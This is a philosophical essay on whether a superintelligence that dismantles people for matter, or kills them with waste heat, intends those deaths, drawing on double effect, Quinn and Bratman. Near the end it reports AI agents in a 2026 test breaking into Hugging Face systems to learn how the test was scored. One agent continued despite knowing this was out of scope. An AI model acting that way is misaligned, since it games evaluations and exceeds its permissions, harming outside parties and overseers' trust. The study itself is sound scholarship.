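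Suppose instead that the machine wants a plain for its solar cells and kills the people who live there. It would have preferred to find the plain deserted, but its agency is still direct, because it acts on the residents in order to get rid of them. Such killing is eliminative, meaning that the killer gets nothing from the victim that it would have lacked if the victim had never existed. Philosophers often hold that eliminative killing is easier to justify than opportunistic killing. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants*, calls this view the standard line.

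Jonathan Quong relied on this distinction to argue that we may kill an innocent person who threatens our life, although we may not use a bystander as a tool for survival. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) replies that the distinction is plausible at first sight but does not adequately explain why killing the threat is permissible. Even if Quong is right, his argument does not excuse the machine, because the residents of the plain threaten nobody's life and merely live where the machine wants to build.

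An agent can have both kinds of reason at once. Seth Lazar, whose book on war Walen discusses, uses a mixed kind of agency to explain what is wrong with killing civilians. A machine might clear the plain of its residents and then send their bodies to its factories. If it would have killed them for the land alone, their matter is a bonus, but if it killed them only because the land and the matter together were worth the effort, it killed them partly to use them as material.

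A less attentive machine might build on the plain without clearing it, lowering its foundations onto the houses in the same places as it would if they were empty. Quinn suggests that someone who drives over hostages to reach a criminal does not directly intend to harm them, since he would drive the same way if they were not there. By the same reasoning, the machine's agency is indirect.

Muir takes a different view of a similar case, in which rescuers can reach five people only by driving over one person who is trapped on the road. She says the one person's involvement serves the rescuers' purpose, because they cannot save the five until they have run over the one. The two disagree because Quinn compares the case with one in which the road is empty, while Muir compares it with one in which the person is still there and the rescuers cannot get past because they do not run her over.

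Muir's comparison implies that a machine that builds over a village uses the villagers, because it cannot build there without crushing them. But by the same reasoning, a tactical bomber uses a night watchman inside the factory he bombs, because he cannot destroy the building without blowing up the watchman. To count the watchman's death as a side effect, we should instead compare the case with one in which the watchman is absent, as Quinn does.

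This has the uncomfortable result that ignoring a village is easier for a machine to justify than noticing the villagers and removing them. Quinn meant his distinction to make direct agency harder to justify, not to make indirect agency easier to justify. His view therefore does not imply that the machine may build there, only that it would need a better reason to clear the village first, even if the same people died.

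Waste heat is the clearest example of indirect agency, and Foot described a smaller case of the same kind. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. The doctors don't use him to save the five, yet most people think it would be wrong to make the gas.

Muir argues that Quinn's version of double effect gives the wrong answer about the fumes, so Quinn has to rely on a separate principle, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. She objects that this principle would also rule out tactical bombing, since the bomber does harm just as actively. She then considers whether timing distinguishes the two cases, since the fumes reach the patient before the doctors can save anyone. If timing matters, waste heat is more like the fumes, because people would die long before the machine finished its project.

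### One part in ten trillion

A machine that processes the whole crust, people included, is harder to classify. Eight billion people with an average mass of 60 kilograms come to 4.8 × 10¹¹ kilograms, or roughly 5 × 10¹¹. (An average of 50 kilograms, which allows for more children, would give 4 × 10¹¹.) The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the human share is

4.8 × 10¹¹ ÷ 6 × 10²⁴ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

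or about one part in 10¹³. The crust is much lighter than the whole Earth, at something like 2.8 × 10²² kilograms, but people would still add only about two parts in 10¹¹ to it. If the machine worked through the crust at a steady rate for a century, it would spend about a twentieth of a second on human bodies.

So the plan would go slightly worse on an empty planet, though by an amount the machine might never measure. People can still be a means to an end when they contribute this little. A clerk who steals a penny from each of a million accounts uses every one of those accounts, although he would hardly notice if one were missing. Similarly, a terror bomber uses each civilian he bombs, because his plan is to bomb civilians and she is one of them. This is true even though she adds almost nothing to his campaign and he would drop the same bombs if she happened to be away that night.

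The example of the civilian suggests that the size of the contribution matters less than what the planner selects. The terror bomber picks his target because civilians are there. A machine that draws a boundary around the crust and processes everything inside has not picked anything for that reason, since it would draw the same boundary and run the same equipment on an empty planet. It processes people because it makes no effort to exclude them, not in order to gain their matter.

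The machine uses people's bodies in the sense that their atoms end up in whatever it builds, but its defender can say that this use is an afterthought and that it processes people only because they are in the crust. Similarly, a driver who accidentally hits a deer and then eats it has used the deer, but he did not hit it for the meat. His use of the deer begins after the harm is done, whereas Quinn's definition concerns what the agent involves the victims in and why.

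This defence depends on how the machine decides what to take. If it evaluates the crust as a single block, people are not part of its reasons for taking it. If it evaluates each cubic metre separately and takes those whose contents are worth having, then when it takes a cubic metre with a person in it, it has selected that person's body for its matter, and its defender can no longer compare it to the driver.

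If some people escaped in balloons, a machine that needed only a certain amount of metal would let them go. A paperclip maximizer would go after them as long as it could make more paperclips from their bodies than from the resources the chase would use. So for the maximizer, processing the crust is only an efficient way to begin harvesting people. People in the crust are in much the same position as people in the village under the foundations when the machine's need is limited.

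### Jack, Sam and the bomber who misses

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's distinction misclassifies agents. In one of their examples, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is sitting nearby and Jack would feel awkward, so he invents a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver hits and kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam came to harm as a result. Jack's agency is therefore direct by the wording of Quinn's definition, even though all he did was tell a small lie that turned out disastrously.

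They also give a version for readers who think the definition should cover only harm that the agent foresees. In this version, Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and that one of them will hit Sam, but he sends Sam anyway without warning him. Fischer and colleagues still consider this a model case of indirect agency because Jack, like the tactical bomber, has no use for the harm he foresees.

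Quinn might reply that the drive harmed Sam, but being out of the library did not, and that Jack would have been just as happy to get rid of him in some other way. Fischer and colleagues answer that the terror bomber could similarly say that he needs the civilians to look dead, that looking dead does them no harm, and that he would have been just as happy to achieve this with special effects. If the harm must come from exactly the feature that serves the agent's purpose, the terror bomber's agency is indirect. If it can come from something merely connected with that feature, we need to know how close the connection must be, which is the closeness problem again.

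The harvester cannot use this excuse, because taking people's bodies apart both serves its purpose and injures them. A machine that clears a plain by ordering the residents onto ships it knows will sink is more like Jack. It wants them off the plain and has no use for their drowning, so if Fischer and colleagues are right about Jack, the machine's agency is indirect. Yet governments have emptied provinces by marching the inhabitants into deserts where many died, and they seem to have treated those people as obstacles to remove. Quinn's classification is more plausible than his critics' in this case. Jack's case may seem different only because his errand is hard to take seriously.

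In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Nelkin and Rickless keep Quinn's distinction but limit it to cases where the agent can't achieve a good without someone being harmed, the harm is the smallest that would achieve it, and the agent foresees the harm. The last condition excludes the Jack who knows nothing about the race. The first excludes the Jack who does know, because he could have avoided the harm by warning Sam or asking Mary out on another day.

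Fischer and colleagues imagine a bomb in a black box beside some valuable books. In one case, we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box, and it explodes once she has carried it far enough from the books. In another, we carry the box across the library ourselves, put it on the table where Mary is working, and run. On Quinn's view, our action is harder to justify in the first case, because there we use Mary to move the bomb. Fischer and colleagues think it is equally hard to justify in both. They add that the second case seems so objectionable partly because Mary's death serves no purpose. Deaths from waste heat arguably serve no purpose either.

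We could have sent a robot in the first case and warned Mary in the second, so Nelkin and Rickless can set both aside. But a critic could easily change the examples to rule out these alternatives. A better reply is that no one may kill Mary to save some books, and when two acts are so far from permissible, it is hard to tell whether one is worse. If the bomb threatened five people instead of the books, sending Mary off with it would resemble pushing a man in front of a trolley, and leaving it on her table would resemble turning the trolley towards her. Many people see a difference between those two acts.

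Quinn's definition also has trouble with a terror bomber who tries to hit a school but hits a hospital. What she intended for the children never happened, so it did not contribute to anyone's harm, and by the definition her agency is indirect. Yet Fischer and colleagues think she is morally on a par with a bomber who hits the school. Requiring foresight does not solve this problem, because she did not foresee the deaths at the hospital.

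McMahan does solve it, by referring only to what the agent intends and believes. On his definition, an act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent intends an effect on someone that is bad for them in itself, that the agent believes is bad for them under another description, or that the agent believes will cause them significant harm or make such harm highly probable. The bomber meets this definition whatever she hits, and so does a harvester whose collecting machines break down before they reach anyone. The Jack who knows about the race also meets it, so McMahan's and Quinn's versions give the same result for him.

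Fischer and colleagues also object to the word "involve". Quinn discussed a case he attributed to David Lewis, in which a bomber wants enemy leaders to see explosions over a city and conclude that he has destroyed it. The explosions occur an instant before they kill anyone, so the bomber does not strictly need to physically affect the civilians. Quinn replied that the bomber still involves them, since he wants bombs to explode over them. Fischer and colleagues then imagine a second bomber, whose plane convinces the leaders by creating an optical illusion as it begins an approach that no one can stop. If this illusion involves the civilians, the word hardly means anything. If it does not, the second bomber's agency is indirect, although his act seems just as bad as the first bomber's.

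Fischer and colleagues are equally sceptical of the Kantian rationale. The tactical bomber's victims have not consented to their deaths any more than the terror bomber's have, so a lack of consent cannot show why only the terror bomber acts wrongly. They also find it unclear what it means to treat people as if they were there for one's purposes. Harvesting gives the phrase a fairly clear meaning, since the machine treats people as a stock of material. But the objection about consent still applies, because people on an overheated planet have not agreed to die either.

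### Jurors, uncles and organ donors

Quinn's wording also covers acts that are clearly permissible. McMahan points out that summoning a juror deliberately involves her in a trial and thereby restricts her liberty. In another of his examples, you ask your uncle to run out in the rain and roll up your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and he is struck. Fischer and colleagues mention a commander who orders troops into battle in a justified war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is also a direct agent, so Quinn's distinction cannot explain why many people think his act permissible.

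To deal with jurors, Quinn adds that direct agency makes an act harder to justify only if the act would violate one of the victim's rights regardless of what the agent intended. A juror has no right to ignore the summons, and your uncle has no right never to be asked for a favour. This restriction does not help the harvester, because anyone who has rights at all has a right not to be taken apart.

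McMahan thinks the restriction excludes too much. In one of his cases, a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless she gives him first aid immediately. She is willing to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease from his blood. Then she notices his organ donor card and decides to let him die so that two of her friends can have his organs. If he has no right to her help, there is no special objection to what she does under Quinn's principle. A superintelligence that declined to stop a pandemic because it wanted the bodies would be taking the same attitude on a larger scale.

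In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless offer a way to avoid this result. They call Quinn's view a "dependent right" rationale and defend an "independent right" rationale instead. If people have a right against harmful use that does not depend on their other rights, the passer-by might violate it even though she did not owe the victim first aid. McMahan also gives up Quinn's restriction. He proposes that certain facts can cancel the usual objection to direct agency, such as that the victim has a duty to do what the agent intends for them, has consented to it, or is guilty of wrongdoing. None of these applies to harvesting, because people have no duty to serve as raw material, and the machine's victims have neither agreed to it nor done anything to deserve it.

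In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, Reibetanz (1998) argues that people can do permissible things for the same reasons that Quinn thinks make an act wrong. If those reasons made every such act wrong, the doctrine would condemn acts that its supporters want it to permit. A similar problem arises for a superintelligence that sees people only as material. It would presumably still see them that way while it was overheating the planet, even though it had no use for their bodies. If this attitude makes harvesting wrong, it is not obvious why it doesn't also make the heating wrong.

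### Benefits at other people's expense

Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, tries to defend an objection to using people that does not depend on anyone's intentions. He considers Quinn's "harmful involvement" account an excellent attempt to solve the closeness problem. But he thinks a morality that tells us above all to avoid bad intentions is narcissistic, because it puts the purity of our own hearts ahead of other people's welfare.

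Nye objects similarly to the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In his example, a trolley is heading towards five people, and a utilitarian called Alastair is creeping up on a fat man to push him into its path. You could shout a warning. If pushing the man were wrong only because you would be doing harm, it would be permissible to keep quiet and let Alastair save the five. Nye thinks keeping quiet would be wrong, even if Alastair were a humanoid robot, a giant Roomba or a moving steel rod.

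His own principle is that the benefits of our conduct for some people do not count in its favour, or count less strongly, "if they come at the expense of others". To make this more precise, he distinguishes saving people by ensuring that events occur which harm someone else from saving them while failing to prevent such events. If a rescuer saves five swimmers and leaves a sixth to drown, the drowning does nothing to save the five, so their rescue counts in full. But when Alastair pushes the man, the collision that saves the five also kills the man, so saving them counts for less.

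Nye's principle gives less weight to any good the machine does with the matter it harvests. If the machine makes hedonium, the pleasure is discounted because it comes at the expense of the people whose bodies it took apart. Paperclips would provide no benefit to discount. Because the principle discounts benefits and does not separately prohibit harvesting, a large enough benefit might still justify the harvest, unless benefits at other people's expense count for nothing.

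The principle may treat waste heat the same way. The machine produces its benefits by running computers and factories, which also produce the heat that kills people. On Nye's more precise wording, the machine therefore benefits some people by ensuring that events occur which harm others. Nye would probably accept this, because he doubts the common view that we may kill people as a side effect of saving others. To him, driving over one person trapped on a road to save five from drowning seems about as abhorrent as pushing the man in front of the trolley.

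Quinn's distinction between people whom a machine uses and people who are merely exposed to its waste heat would then matter much less. But Nye's principle has the advantage of not requiring the machine to have any intentions. It could also condemn people who could have switched the machine off but let it continue for the sake of the hedonium.

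## Whether a planning machine has intentions

Unlike Nye's principle, most views of harvesting apply only if the machine has intentions. Both the traditional doctrine of double effect and Quinn's version apply only to agents that aim at some results and merely foresee others.

An agent might fall outside the doctrine because, like a flood, it intends nothing. The deaths it caused would then be neither means nor side effects, since a side effect in the doctrine's sense accompanies something the agent does intend. Or an agent might fall outside it because it intends everything it foresees, so it could never use the tactical bomber's defence. There are arguments for both views of a planning machine.

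### Three marks of an intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what intentions do. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argues that people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. He therefore objects to earlier attempts to reduce an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs. A woman can want both to stay in bed and to catch the early train, but she can't sensibly intend both. Bratman later applied the account to the two bombers. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he says he is interested in the "commonsense psychology" behind the doctrine, not in the doctrine itself.

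In his version the terror bomber attacks a school, and the intention to kill the children affects his planning in three ways. He has to work out how to kill them, including which bombs to use and when the school will be full. He also has to reject conflicting plans. If he is thinking of moving troops nearby and realises that this would make the enemy evacuate the school, he must give up either the troop movement or the raid. Finally, he keeps adjusting his plan until he succeeds, so if the children move to another building, he changes his target. The tactical bomber, who attacks a factory next to the school, doesn't plan around killing the children in any of these ways. He would be glad of a troop movement that emptied the school, and he wouldn't change his target if the children moved.

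A planner that works by search generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, scores the predictions and carries out the best sequence. If it settles on harvesting and leaves the details for later, it meets all three marks of intending to take people apart. It has to work out how to find people and what equipment to build. It rejects any scheme that would let people leave the planet before it reached them, and if a collecting machine breaks down, it sends another.

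None of the marks of intention applies to the deaths. The planner never has to work out how to make sure that people are dead, and it does not check for survivors among those whose matter it already has. It is harder to observe whether the planner rejects plans because people would survive, since almost any plan that lets people live also lets them keep their bodies. The planner would reject those plans whether it objected to people's survival or only to the loss of material. Only an unusual option, such as copying people's minds without using extra resources before dismantling their bodies, would reveal which it objected to.

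Many planning machines never commit to a plan. In a common engineering technique, the machine carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds, discards the rest and searches again from its new state. Its earlier plans neither give it problems to solve nor narrow its options. It stops people from leaving because plans that let them leave score badly in each search, not because it has already decided to harvest them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper that applies Bratman to AI, cites the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as choice with commitment. Under that definition, a machine that always searches afresh has no intentions, because it makes choices without committing to them.

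But a superintelligence would probably make some commitments. Bratman thought people need them because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A faster thinker needs them less, but a machine rearranging the solar system would have parts so far apart that signals between them took hours. Those parts could cooperate only if each could rely on what the others would do.

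The marks apply least well to a trained policy that represents no plan and maps what it observes directly to an action. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that such algorithms have mastered several games at superhuman level, although they may not explicitly predict the outcomes of their actions. A harvester like this would never reason about means or compare plans. It might still persist in chasing a person who ran away, because training had rewarded it for reaching matter in many different situations. But a plant that keeps turning towards the light is persistent too, so persistence alone is weak evidence of intention. Because the policy would not foresee the deaths either, the doctrine would have nothing to classify.

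Training may produce planning that nobody designed, so we can't rule out plans in a system from the way engineers train it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments on large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots. The experiments try to read sub-goals out of a model's internal states, change them, and check whether the model's output then agrees with the target sub-goal. If such a change reliably redirects everything the model does afterwards, the model has something like Bratman's first mark. The planner is the more important case, because it is hard to believe that a machine could dismantle a civilisation that was fighting back without predicting anything.

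### Choosing a whole future

Bratman also raised a problem, the "package deal", that makes planners look as if they intend too much. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets it out as three plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. A fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of an action without intending it.
2. A fully rational agent who takes an important side effect into account, and then decides to act, decides to bring about the side effect too.
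3. An agent intends whatever it decides to do.

After thinking hard about the children next to the factory, the tactical bomber chose a future in which both the factory and the children are gone over one in which both remain. If he intends what he chose, he intends their deaths. Rozeboom distinguishes this problem from the closeness problem, which concerns only harms tightly bound to the means. The chosen future includes everything the agent considered, however remote, so it also includes deaths from waste heat.

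The problem is more pressing for a machine that scores complete future states. Such a machine chooses the plan *p* with the highest expected score,

E[U | p] = Σ P(s | p) × U(s),

where the sum runs over every possible future state *s*, P(s | p) is the probability of that state if the machine follows the plan, and U(s) is the state's score. A person deliberating attends to a few features of each option, but here each state includes everything the machine can represent, from the number of paperclips to the temperature of the sea. Suppose that harvesting people leads to a state worth 101 points and sparing them leads to one worth 100. The machine selects the state worth 101, in which everyone is dead. The calculation does not label the paperclips as the end, the dismantling as the means and the deaths as a side effect. It takes in whole states and produces a number for each plan.

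Bratman rejects the third claim. He agrees that agents should choose between whole packages, because someone who sets aside each drawback separately never considers what the drawbacks amount to together. But a choice ends deliberation, whereas an intention shapes what the agent thinks and does afterwards. The tactical bomber has chosen a future in which the children die, but he hasn't thereby taken on the task of killing them. According to Rozeboom, Bratman also relies on agents' personal policies to explain why they don't intend side effects. A bomber with a policy of never aiming at children's deaths can't consistently intend those deaths, even when he chooses a package that includes them.

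This answer's account of what happens after a choice also applies to a planner that makes commitments. Once it has scored the states, it keeps a list of things to do and can delete the rest of the prediction. The list includes dismantling bodies but not killing people. The answer works less well for a machine that starts a new search at every step, since each choice leads only to another choice. On Bratman's view, that machine presumably has no intentions about the future, so it intends neither the deaths nor the dismantling. That is an odd conclusion about a machine that will reliably do whatever it takes to get people's bodies. One could reply that its choices fit together as if it had a plan, and some formal definitions of machine intention rely on such patterns.

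Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) suggests a way to distinguish what even this machine intends from what it only foresees. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. The harvester's predicted state may include eleven more kilograms of carbon and one more dead person. If the carbon is missing, the machine goes back for it. If the person turns out to be alive although the machine has her carbon, it corrects its records. The entry for carbon therefore works like the shopping list and the entry for death like the detective's, although both belong to the same prediction.

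Bratman's appeal to personal policies helps less. Rozeboom objects that an agent without a suitable policy might just as well intend the whole package. A paperclip maximizer has no policy against aiming at deaths, so it would intend them. A second machine with the same plan and such a policy would not, even though the policy would make no difference to anyone the machines dismantled.

Rozeboom's objection assumes that an unscrupulous agent will intend the deaths unless something prevents it. That may be true of someone who has just embraced a whole scenario. With a planner, we can look at what the plan contains, and if nothing in it depends on bringing the deaths about, a lack of scruples does not make them part of it. Bratman's marks are enough to make the distinction for this planner, without the policies.

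Two other philosophers reject the second claim. Gilbert Harman argued that decisions should be as simple as possible, to save mental effort, and that agents can expect side effects without including them in their decisions. Stewart Goetz held that a decision includes only the features that the agent takes to count in favour of the action. Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks the father has not fully settled what to do, because settling it requires him to become willing to leave the child at school.

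This is persuasive about the father, who is torn, but a paperclip maximizer has no reluctance to overcome, because the deaths don't lower its score. Goetz's view could then be true of the machine even if it is false of people. On that view, the machine's decision would not include the deaths as long as they added nothing to the score. If the machine expected dead people to cause it less trouble, and this was one of the features that favoured the plan, Goetz would have to include the deaths in the decision.

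Rozeboom's own solution is that people attach purposes to their options before they choose. In his example, a woman is considering asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. Asking would also distract the supervisor from a colleague's poor work, and she might be glad of that, but it isn't why she would ask. While still deliberating, she already has a conditional intention to ask in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. Once she decides to ask, the condition is met and she intends to ask for that purpose, but she does not intend the distraction.

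Similarly, a planner that reasons backwards from its goal considers dismantling people only because it is looking for carbon. But a planner that generates sequences at random and scores the results gives no step a purpose in advance, and might adopt a step without ever identifying why it helps. Two machines could therefore dismantle people in the same way and for the same gain, but only one would have the kind of intentions Rozeboom describes.

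Peet (2023) makes a more radical proposal in *Contrastive Intentions*, arguing that people never simply intend to do something, but intend to do one thing rather than another. In side-effect cases, it can sound wrong to say that someone intends an action, yet acceptable to say that they intend it rather than some alternative. On this view, the harvesting machine may not intend to kill everyone, but does intend to kill everyone rather than go without their carbon. The doctrine would then need rewriting, because under it, a death is either intended or not, whatever the alternative.

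### Bodies listed as feedstock

The discussion so far assumes that the machine's predictions include the deaths. A planner might instead represent a woman as 60 kilograms of feedstock, about 11 of them carbon, with a position and a speed, but record nothing about whether she is alive. Its prediction of the result of processing her would then include less feedstock and more extracted carbon, but not her death.

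On the strict reading, this planner doesn't intend her death. If its list is all it knows, it doesn't foresee her death either, so the death isn't a side effect as the doctrine defines one. The planner is more like a driver who reverses over a pile of leaves without knowing that a child is hidden in it. We would ask whether the driver should have checked, which is a question about negligence. Ashton explains that recklessness in English law requires awareness of the risk, so it would not cover this case.

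Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give an example that supports this verdict. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues conclude that intention depends on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. If so, a planner that represents people only as feedstock would not even intend to take people apart. Quinn's charge of deliberately involving people would then not apply to it either. Pruss's charge still would, because on his view an agent accomplishes what it does to a person however it describes her.

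A superintelligence as a whole is unlikely to be ignorant that harvesting people kills them. People would hide, organise and shoot back, so the machine would have to predict their behaviour to catch them, and the obvious way to do that is to treat them as living things that want to stay alive. If it had learned from human writing, it would also have come across death constantly. But knowledge in one part of a system need not reach the part that makes the plan. One component might use a detailed model of human fear to defeat armies and capture people, while another schedules the captives for processing by weight and composition. Similarly, a company's purchasing department may buy a solvent without knowing that it is lethal, even though the company's toxicologist knows.

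If the two components belong to one agent, it seems right to say that this agent foresees the deaths. It has the information and has used it to catch its victims. A general who orders his staff to "process the remaining units" still knows what will happen to them, even though his order avoids the word "people". The absence of the deaths from the final schedule would show that the plan does not depend on them, as the strict reader argues, but not that the machine was unaware of them.

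Ashton suggests a more awkward case, in which an algorithm might misjudge the likelihood of a result in order not to count as intending it. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as equivalent to knowing it. Ashton adds that such blindness would be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a human defendant. A trial judge once reminded a jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to look inside, but investigators with access to an algorithm can inspect its predictions.

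Training could produce this failure to predict deaths without any scheming by the machine. Suppose developers penalise every plan in which the machine predicts a death. The machine can avoid the penalty by finding plans that kill nobody or by becoming worse at predicting deaths. If it becomes worse at predicting them, it has a better defence under the doctrine than a machine that predicts accurately and carries out the same plan. A supporter of the doctrine could answer that ignorance is no excuse when an agent acquires it to escape a restriction. But the training process removed the predictions, and the machine may never have aimed to avoid them. The fault would then lie mainly with the developers, who rewarded the machine for failing to predict deaths.

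### Whether playing the role is enough

Bratman's marks describe what intentions do. On a functional account, any state that does these things is an intention, whether in a person or a machine. Daniel Dennett defended a related view, that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. Ashton likewise assumes that intent does not require a human brain. Ward and colleagues are more cautious. They define the reasons for which a system chooses an action but distinguish these from intentional mental states, so someone could accept their definition and still deny that the machine has a mind.

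Functional accounts are easiest to apply to language agents, which are programs built around a large language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that these agents keep files recording their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, such agents draw up a detailed plan each day and revise it based on what they remember. If an agent consults its plan before acting, the plan can give it further problems to solve and rule out conflicting options. Such an agent fits Bratman's account of intention better than a machine that searches afresh at every step, although that machine may be much better at achieving its goals.

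Philosophers disagree about whether language models have mental states such as intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining their internal representations and dispositions to act. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise common arguments that language models have no mental states. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

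Such a test also has to work outside carefully chosen examples. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that identifies internal states as beliefs, desires or intentions by their characteristic functions. The paper argues that "ecological worries" undermine the tools researchers use to apply this method, even in standard cases.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence that these systems have the agency people ascribe to them. It discusses an argument that a model's words are genuinely about things because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if this is right, the paper says, it doesn't follow that the model does the mapping intentionally. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", which is easily confused with intention. A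 map, for example, is about a city but has no intentions. A harvester's internal states could likewise be about carbon without amounting to a plan to get it.

Other accounts require more than a state that plays the right functional role. John Searle argued that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. If he was right and the superintelligence has no consciousness, it intends nothing, however sophisticated its planning. Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that it would be conscious in the ways that matter, could then agree that the deaths it causes are unintended, like deaths in a flood.

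Anscombe's account is based on practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man in a shop knows that he is buying butter because that is what he is there to do, while a detective following him has to look. A planner that predicts its own movements from its plan seems to have something comparable, but a trained policy may have to observe its own behavior, as the detective does, to know what it is doing. Anscombe also held that intentional actions are those to which a certain kind of "Why?" question applies. If asked why it was dismantling a woman, the harvester could truthfully answer that it was doing so to get her carbon.

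In Pamela Hieronymi's account, a person who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, which is why others can ask for their reasons. A paperclip maximizer can give its reasons and will switch to a more efficient method if someone shows it one, but it will not change its goal because someone points out that its victims matter. If being answerable requires responding to moral reasons, the machine isn't answerable. Some human murderers aren't either, yet people still judge that they intended to kill.

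The account of intention that the doctrine needs depends on how we use it. If we use it to select plans, functional intentions are enough, since a machine without consciousness could reject any plan with a step that works by killing someone. If we use it to explain what is corrupt about an agent who aims at death, consciousness and answerability matter more. Moschella's argument that people shape their characters by what they choose depends on the agent having a character to shape. The debate about harvesting is mostly about whether the plan is permissible, so the functional account is more relevant, and a committed planner has intentions on that account.

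### Motives in recorded reasoning

Investigators have already had to decide what AI agents were trying to do. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the text they produced while working out what to do next.

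METR had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive expressed in them. The reviewing agents tagged 97 transcripts for seeking information about, or access to, the program that scored the test, 89 for seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 for helping other agents. When they picked one main motive for each transcript, they chose the scoring program in about 60 per cent of cases and solutions or records in about 30 per cent. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring worked, not at stealing the answers.

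METR could make this judgment about ends and means without deciding whether the agents were conscious. The transcripts also contain evidence about what the agents knew. One agent acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another asked about emailing a dataset's owner for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. In that case, a rule removed an option from consideration, as Bratman would expect of an agent with commitments.

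The evidence has serious limits. METR did not have time to check the motive tags carefully, and its reviewing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Many of the attackers had no clear idea how breaking in would help and hoped to find something interesting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Reasoning that an agent records while deciding is probably better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can still be incomplete. A harvester could write about carbon on every page of its transcript and never mention death, yet still have foreseen the deaths.

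### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts avoid such questions. They argue that AI agents, at least so far, lack intentions of the human kind. Many laws make liability depend on intent, so people who used AI agents to do harm might escape those laws. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, like those courts already use to decide whether someone took reasonable care. In a shorter version of the paper, they explain that the law should hold the people behind the programs responsible, not the programs themselves.

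*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies of their own, and proposes factors for deciding when to attribute intention for a particular legal purpose. It applies this approach to several cases, including wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin partly about the evidence, since goal persistence is one of Bratman's marks of intention, and partly about whether a court needs the concept of intention at all.

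An objective standard would treat deaths from harvesting and deaths from waste heat alike if the risk was equally obvious. That may be sensible for making companies careful, but it can't settle whether the doctrine of double effect permits a plan. The standard also directs attention to the people who launch the machine, who clearly have intentions. If they set it to make hedonium and knew that it would take human bodies apart for matter, they could not avoid the doctrine by showing that the machine intends nothing. They would have chosen the machine as their means, so the arguments about whether the deaths are part of the plan would apply to them.

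## Formal tests of machine intention applied to harvesting

Several computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough for a program to check it. Their definitions use a machine's goals and its model of what causes what, so applying them doesn't require first deciding whether the machine has a mind. No definition is generally accepted, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the matter an open problem, noting that a well-known textbook described the attempt as "the road to hell". Four proposals published between 2017 and 2024 are specific enough to apply to harvesting, and they give different answers about whether the machine intends the deaths.

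### Guaranteeing the death

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables, such as whether a person is dead, and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. We guarantee an outcome by replacing the equation for its variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The agent has a utility function that scores every complete outcome.

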